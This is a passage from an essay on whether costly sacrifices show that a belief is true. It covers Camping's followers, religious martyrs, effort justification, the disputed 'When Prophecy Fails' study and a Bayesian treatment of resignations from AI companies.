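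They recruited 23 followers of Family Radio and, for comparison, 29 Seventh-day Adventists. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but they set no date. Their church grew out of the Millerites, who had expected him in 1844. Each person chose between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, after the predicted Judgement Day. The Adventists were mostly willing to wait for a moderately larger sum, as people in such experiments usually are. Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred the $5 even to $500.

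If money is worthless after the end of the world, we can infer a follower's minimum confidence in the date from their choice. A follower who was 50% sure should have passed up the immediate $5 for any later payment over $10, and one who was 90% sure should have waited for anything over $50. Turning down $500 makes sense only for someone at least 99% sure, because a 1% chance of $500 is worth $5. Raising the later payment made almost no difference, and Augenblick and colleagues concluded that the followers' beliefs were extreme and sincere.

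The 99% shouldn't be taken too literally. A follower with private doubts might have felt that accepting the later money would betray God or the others in the Bible class, and $495 is a modest price for avoiding that. Some may also have doubted that the economists would pay, but the Adventists had as much reason to doubt it, and they agreed to wait. The results, together with Fitzpatrick's savings, make it very hard to argue that Camping's followers were pretending.

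The world had not ended by 22 May. Camping first said that a spiritual judgement had taken place and the physical end would come on 21 October, but the following March he admitted he had been wrong. His followers would have turned down the $500 whether or not his arithmetic was right, because they had no way to tell that the end was coming except through him.

This is no reason to think that people who worry about AI resemble Camping's followers in other ways. Camping's date rested on a reading of scripture that few other Christians accepted, while anyone can inspect Omohundro's argument about machines and resources. The experiment shows only that we can't infer that a belief is true from how strongly someone is committed to it. By the money test, Camping's followers were far more committed than Yudkowsky was in his bet with Caplan.

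### The argument from martyrdom

Christians have long argued that the deaths of the martyrs support the truth of their faith. Pascal wrote that he believed only histories whose witnesses were ready to have their throats cut. In 1794 the English clergyman William Paley published a book arguing that the original witnesses of the Christian miracles spent their lives in danger and suffering for what they reported, and that nobody had done the same for any other miracle story.

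The standard answer is that people have died for contradictory beliefs. Mary I of England had about 280 Protestants burned between 1555 and 1558, many of them for denying that the bread at Mass becomes the body of Christ. Under her half-sister Elizabeth I, the government executed nearly 200 Catholics, most of whom believed that it does. Many on each side could have saved themselves by giving way. At least one group was wrong about the bread, and anyone who took martyrdom as strong evidence of truth would have to accept both doctrines.

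Paley's argument is stronger than this answer allows. The sixteenth-century martyrs died for a doctrine they had learned from others, whereas the apostles, on his account, suffered for something they said they had seen. People are much less likely to die for a story they know they made up than for a false doctrine they think is true. If the history is right, the apostles' suffering is good evidence against fraud.

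The apostles' willingness to die for their testimony is weaker evidence against honest error than against lying, since people can misperceive and misremember. There is also early evidence of execution for only a few of the apostles, and the sources seldom record whether they could have escaped by recanting. But Paley was right to treat a witness differently from a convert, and the same distinction matters for people who resign from AI companies.

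### Whether a sacrifice hardens a belief

Making a sacrifice for a belief might even make someone a worse judge of it afterwards. If she gave up a career for the belief and then dropped it, she would have to admit that she had given up the career for nothing. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning suggests that she would therefore look harder for flaws in reassuring evidence, and an older theory in psychology predicts this directly.

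That theory is cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger put forward in 1957. He argued that people find it unpleasant to hold two clashing thoughts, and change one of them to reduce the discomfort. For example, "I suffered to get this" clashes with "this isn't worth much". Since the suffering is hard to deny, people raise their opinion of what they got, an effect psychologists call effort justification.

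In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills tested the idea on 63 college women who had agreed to join discussions about the psychology of sex. They randomly assigned the women to three groups of 21. Before joining, the severe group had to read twelve obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, the mild group read five tamer words, such as "petting", and the third group read nothing. Every woman then heard the same recording, which she believed was a live discussion. The researchers had made it as dull as they could, with three students mumbling about the sexual behaviour of lower animals and contradicting themselves.

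The women rated the discussion and its members on 17 scales running from 0 to 15. The total averaged 195.3 in the severe group, 171.1 in the mild group and 166.7 among those who had read nothing. The severe group's ratings were, on average, about one and a half points higher per scale than the mild group's. The women were assigned at random, so the difference can't be explained by keener women putting up with a harsher test. The mild test made no detectable difference, and Aronson and Mills thought it was too mild to need justifying. Festinger, whose theory predicted the result, administered the grant that helped to pay for the study.

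Sceptics suggested that the explicit reading had aroused the women, or that relief at getting through it had put them in a good mood. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson tried to rule out both explanations in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), using electric shocks instead of obscene words. Stronger shocks made women like a dull group more when they had to take the shocks to join it, but not when the shocks were part of a separate experiment.

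The evidence for effort justification is weaker outside the laboratory. In *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022), Cimino and Thomas followed six sets of recruits through the months-long induction of an American fraternity. The recruits rated how harsh and how fun the process was, and how close they felt to one another. Cimino told The Daily Texan, in *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022), that harshness had slight positive links with solidarity, but that these were "dwarfed" by the effect of fun. The study weakens the case for effort justification but doesn't refute it, because recruits weren't randomly assigned to harsher or gentler treatment, and treatment within one fraternity may not vary enough to reveal much.

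Dissonance theory in general has also had trouble. *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses a study in which 39 laboratories repeated a different classic experiment with 4,898 participants. People wrote essays against their own opinions, and the theory predicted that those who felt free to refuse would shift their opinions more than those who felt they had no choice. The researchers found no significant difference. Nobody seems to have repeated the initiation experiment on anything like that scale.

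Even where the effect is real, self-justification may not be the cause. A reward may just seem better after something unpleasant. Pigeons come to prefer a signal that follows twenty pecks to one that follows a single peck, though both lead to the same food, and few people think pigeons need to justify their effort to themselves.

Effort justification is thus plausible but not firmly established, and the experiments measured how much people liked a group, not what they thought about a question of fact. A researcher who took a large pay cut may come to overrate her colleagues without changing her estimate of the risk. Still, because effort justification might affect such estimates, what people thought before they made a sacrifice deserves more weight than what they say years later. If a former employee gave up her shares because of her estimate of the risk, that estimate can't have started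 as a way to justify the loss, though the need to justify it could be part of why she repeats the estimate ten years later.

### The saucers that did not come

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous evidence that sacrificing for a belief makes people less likely to give it up when the facts contradict it. They studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from space sent her messages. According to the messages, a great flood would come on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue the faithful the day before. One of her chief followers, the physician Charles Laughead, lost his university job for pressing these beliefs on others.

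The psychologists joined the group under false pretences and waited with it through the night. When no saucer came, Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. By the psychologists' account, the group had shunned publicity but now rang the newspapers and looked for converts, and its committed members kept their faith. The psychologists argued that the more a believer had given up, the less she could bear to be wrong, and that winning converts helped to reassure her.

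Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues that this account is false and that Festinger and his colleagues knew it. He drew on Festinger's papers, which, according to Bunk, a Michigan archive unsealed in early 2025. The researchers' notes describe energetic recruiting before the flood was due. Martin had clashed with local police over her preaching to high-school students, and Laughead had sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers, at least one of whom printed it. If the group was already seeking converts, its calls to the press on 21 December are poor evidence that the failed prophecy led it to start.

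Kelly also found that the observers had shaped what they observed. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and burned every bridge, and added, "I can't afford to doubt." His reply clearly describes how a sacrifice might hold a belief in place, but he was answering a plea from a psychologist who was looking for such a statement. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message that God had spared the world only after this announcement.

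The group soon broke up. Martin never defended the failed prophecy in the two dozen volumes of her later teachings, and Laughead doesn't seem to have promoted it again.

Kelly's evidence about the recruiting and the interference is strong, but his claim that belief simply died is less convincing. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly reads these remarks as retreat, but they could equally be attempts to adjust the prophecy to fit what had happened, much as Festinger would have predicted. Martin and Laughead also kept believing in messages from space. The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, reports that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the study.

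The evidence from other groups is mixed. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described Pentecostals who had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. They still believed when they came out, but they didn't try to win converts. A Baha'i group that had also predicted a catastrophe lost members and enthusiasm when it didn't happen. Some people do keep believing something they have sacrificed a lot for, even after events contradict it, but there is little good evidence that the sacrifice is the reason.

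A group's average confidence can also rise without any member becoming more confident. Suppose five members are 90% sure of a prophecy and five are 50% sure, for an average of 70%. When the date passes, the five doubters leave, and the average rises to 90% though nobody has changed their mind. Yudkowsky called this evaporative cooling in an essay, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that he had used Festinger's book as a source. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the book, and it would apply to AI safety too if people who come to think the danger is small move to other work.

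### When an insider's sacrifice is informative

Camping's followers knew only what he had told them about the end of the world. An engineer at an AI company may have seen test results that the public hasn't, and her decision to leave may depend on those results. If so, a sincere person is more likely to make the sacrifice when the danger is real, and the condition set out at the start of this section fails.

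Suppose a company has run secret safety tests, and an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the results were alarming. Suppose also that an engineer who has seen the results has a 10% chance of resigning in protest if they were alarming and a 1% chance if they weren't. If she resigns, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the outsider should raise his estimate from 10% to about 53%. If she had seen only what the newspapers printed, the secret results couldn't have affected her decision, and his estimate should stay at 10%.

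This calculation assumes that the outsider picked one engineer in advance and waited to see what she would do. In practice, he hears about whoever leaves and seldom about those who stay. If 50 engineers saw the results and decided independently, alarming results should have led about five to leave, so a single departure suggests the results weren't alarming.

| Resignations among 50 engineers who saw the results | Likelihood ratio in favour of alarming results | Outsider's probability, starting from 10% |
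|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.03 | 10% |
| 3 | 11 | 56% |
| 5 | 1,370 | 99% |

The table depends on the assumed 10% and 1% chances of resigning, and real figures would be hard to find. Engineers with valuable shares may stay even if they are frightened, and others may think they can do more good from inside. If only 2% would leave over alarming results, one departure among the 50 would be slight evidence that the results were alarming. Whatever the true chances, an outsider who hears of one dramatic resignation should ask how many people saw the same things and stayed.

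Whether people decided independently matters as much as how many resigned. If the five who resigned were close friends who would have left together or not at all, they made one decision, and the outsider's estimate should be about 1.5%, not 99%. Many people in AI safety know one another, read the same essays and defer to the same few experts, so several departures from one social circle may be little more evidence than one.

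A specific claim is also worth more than a general one. In 2014, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung resigned from Theranos, a company that said it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Both had worked with its machines and seen them fail quality checks. Shultz's family later spent more than $400,000 on lawyers when the company pursued him. The two had talked to each other, so they weren't fully independent, but each had handled the evidence, and their allegations were precise enough for others to check. Cheung wrote to a federal regulator, whose inspectors found failings serious enough to put patients in immediate danger.

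People with inside access can still misread what they see. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Google dismissed him the next month. He was plainly sincere and had spent months with a system that few outsiders could use. But most researchers who read the conversations he published thought LaMDA was producing the kind of text one would expect from its training. Once they could read the conversations, the loss of his job no longer had any bearing on whether he was right.

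People who leave AI companies often describe how their employer behaves, which they have seen firsthand, and also estimate the chance that AI will end in catastrophe, which depends mostly on arguments that anyone can read. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is therefore better evidence that something was wrong at OpenAI than that the chance of catastrophe is 70%.
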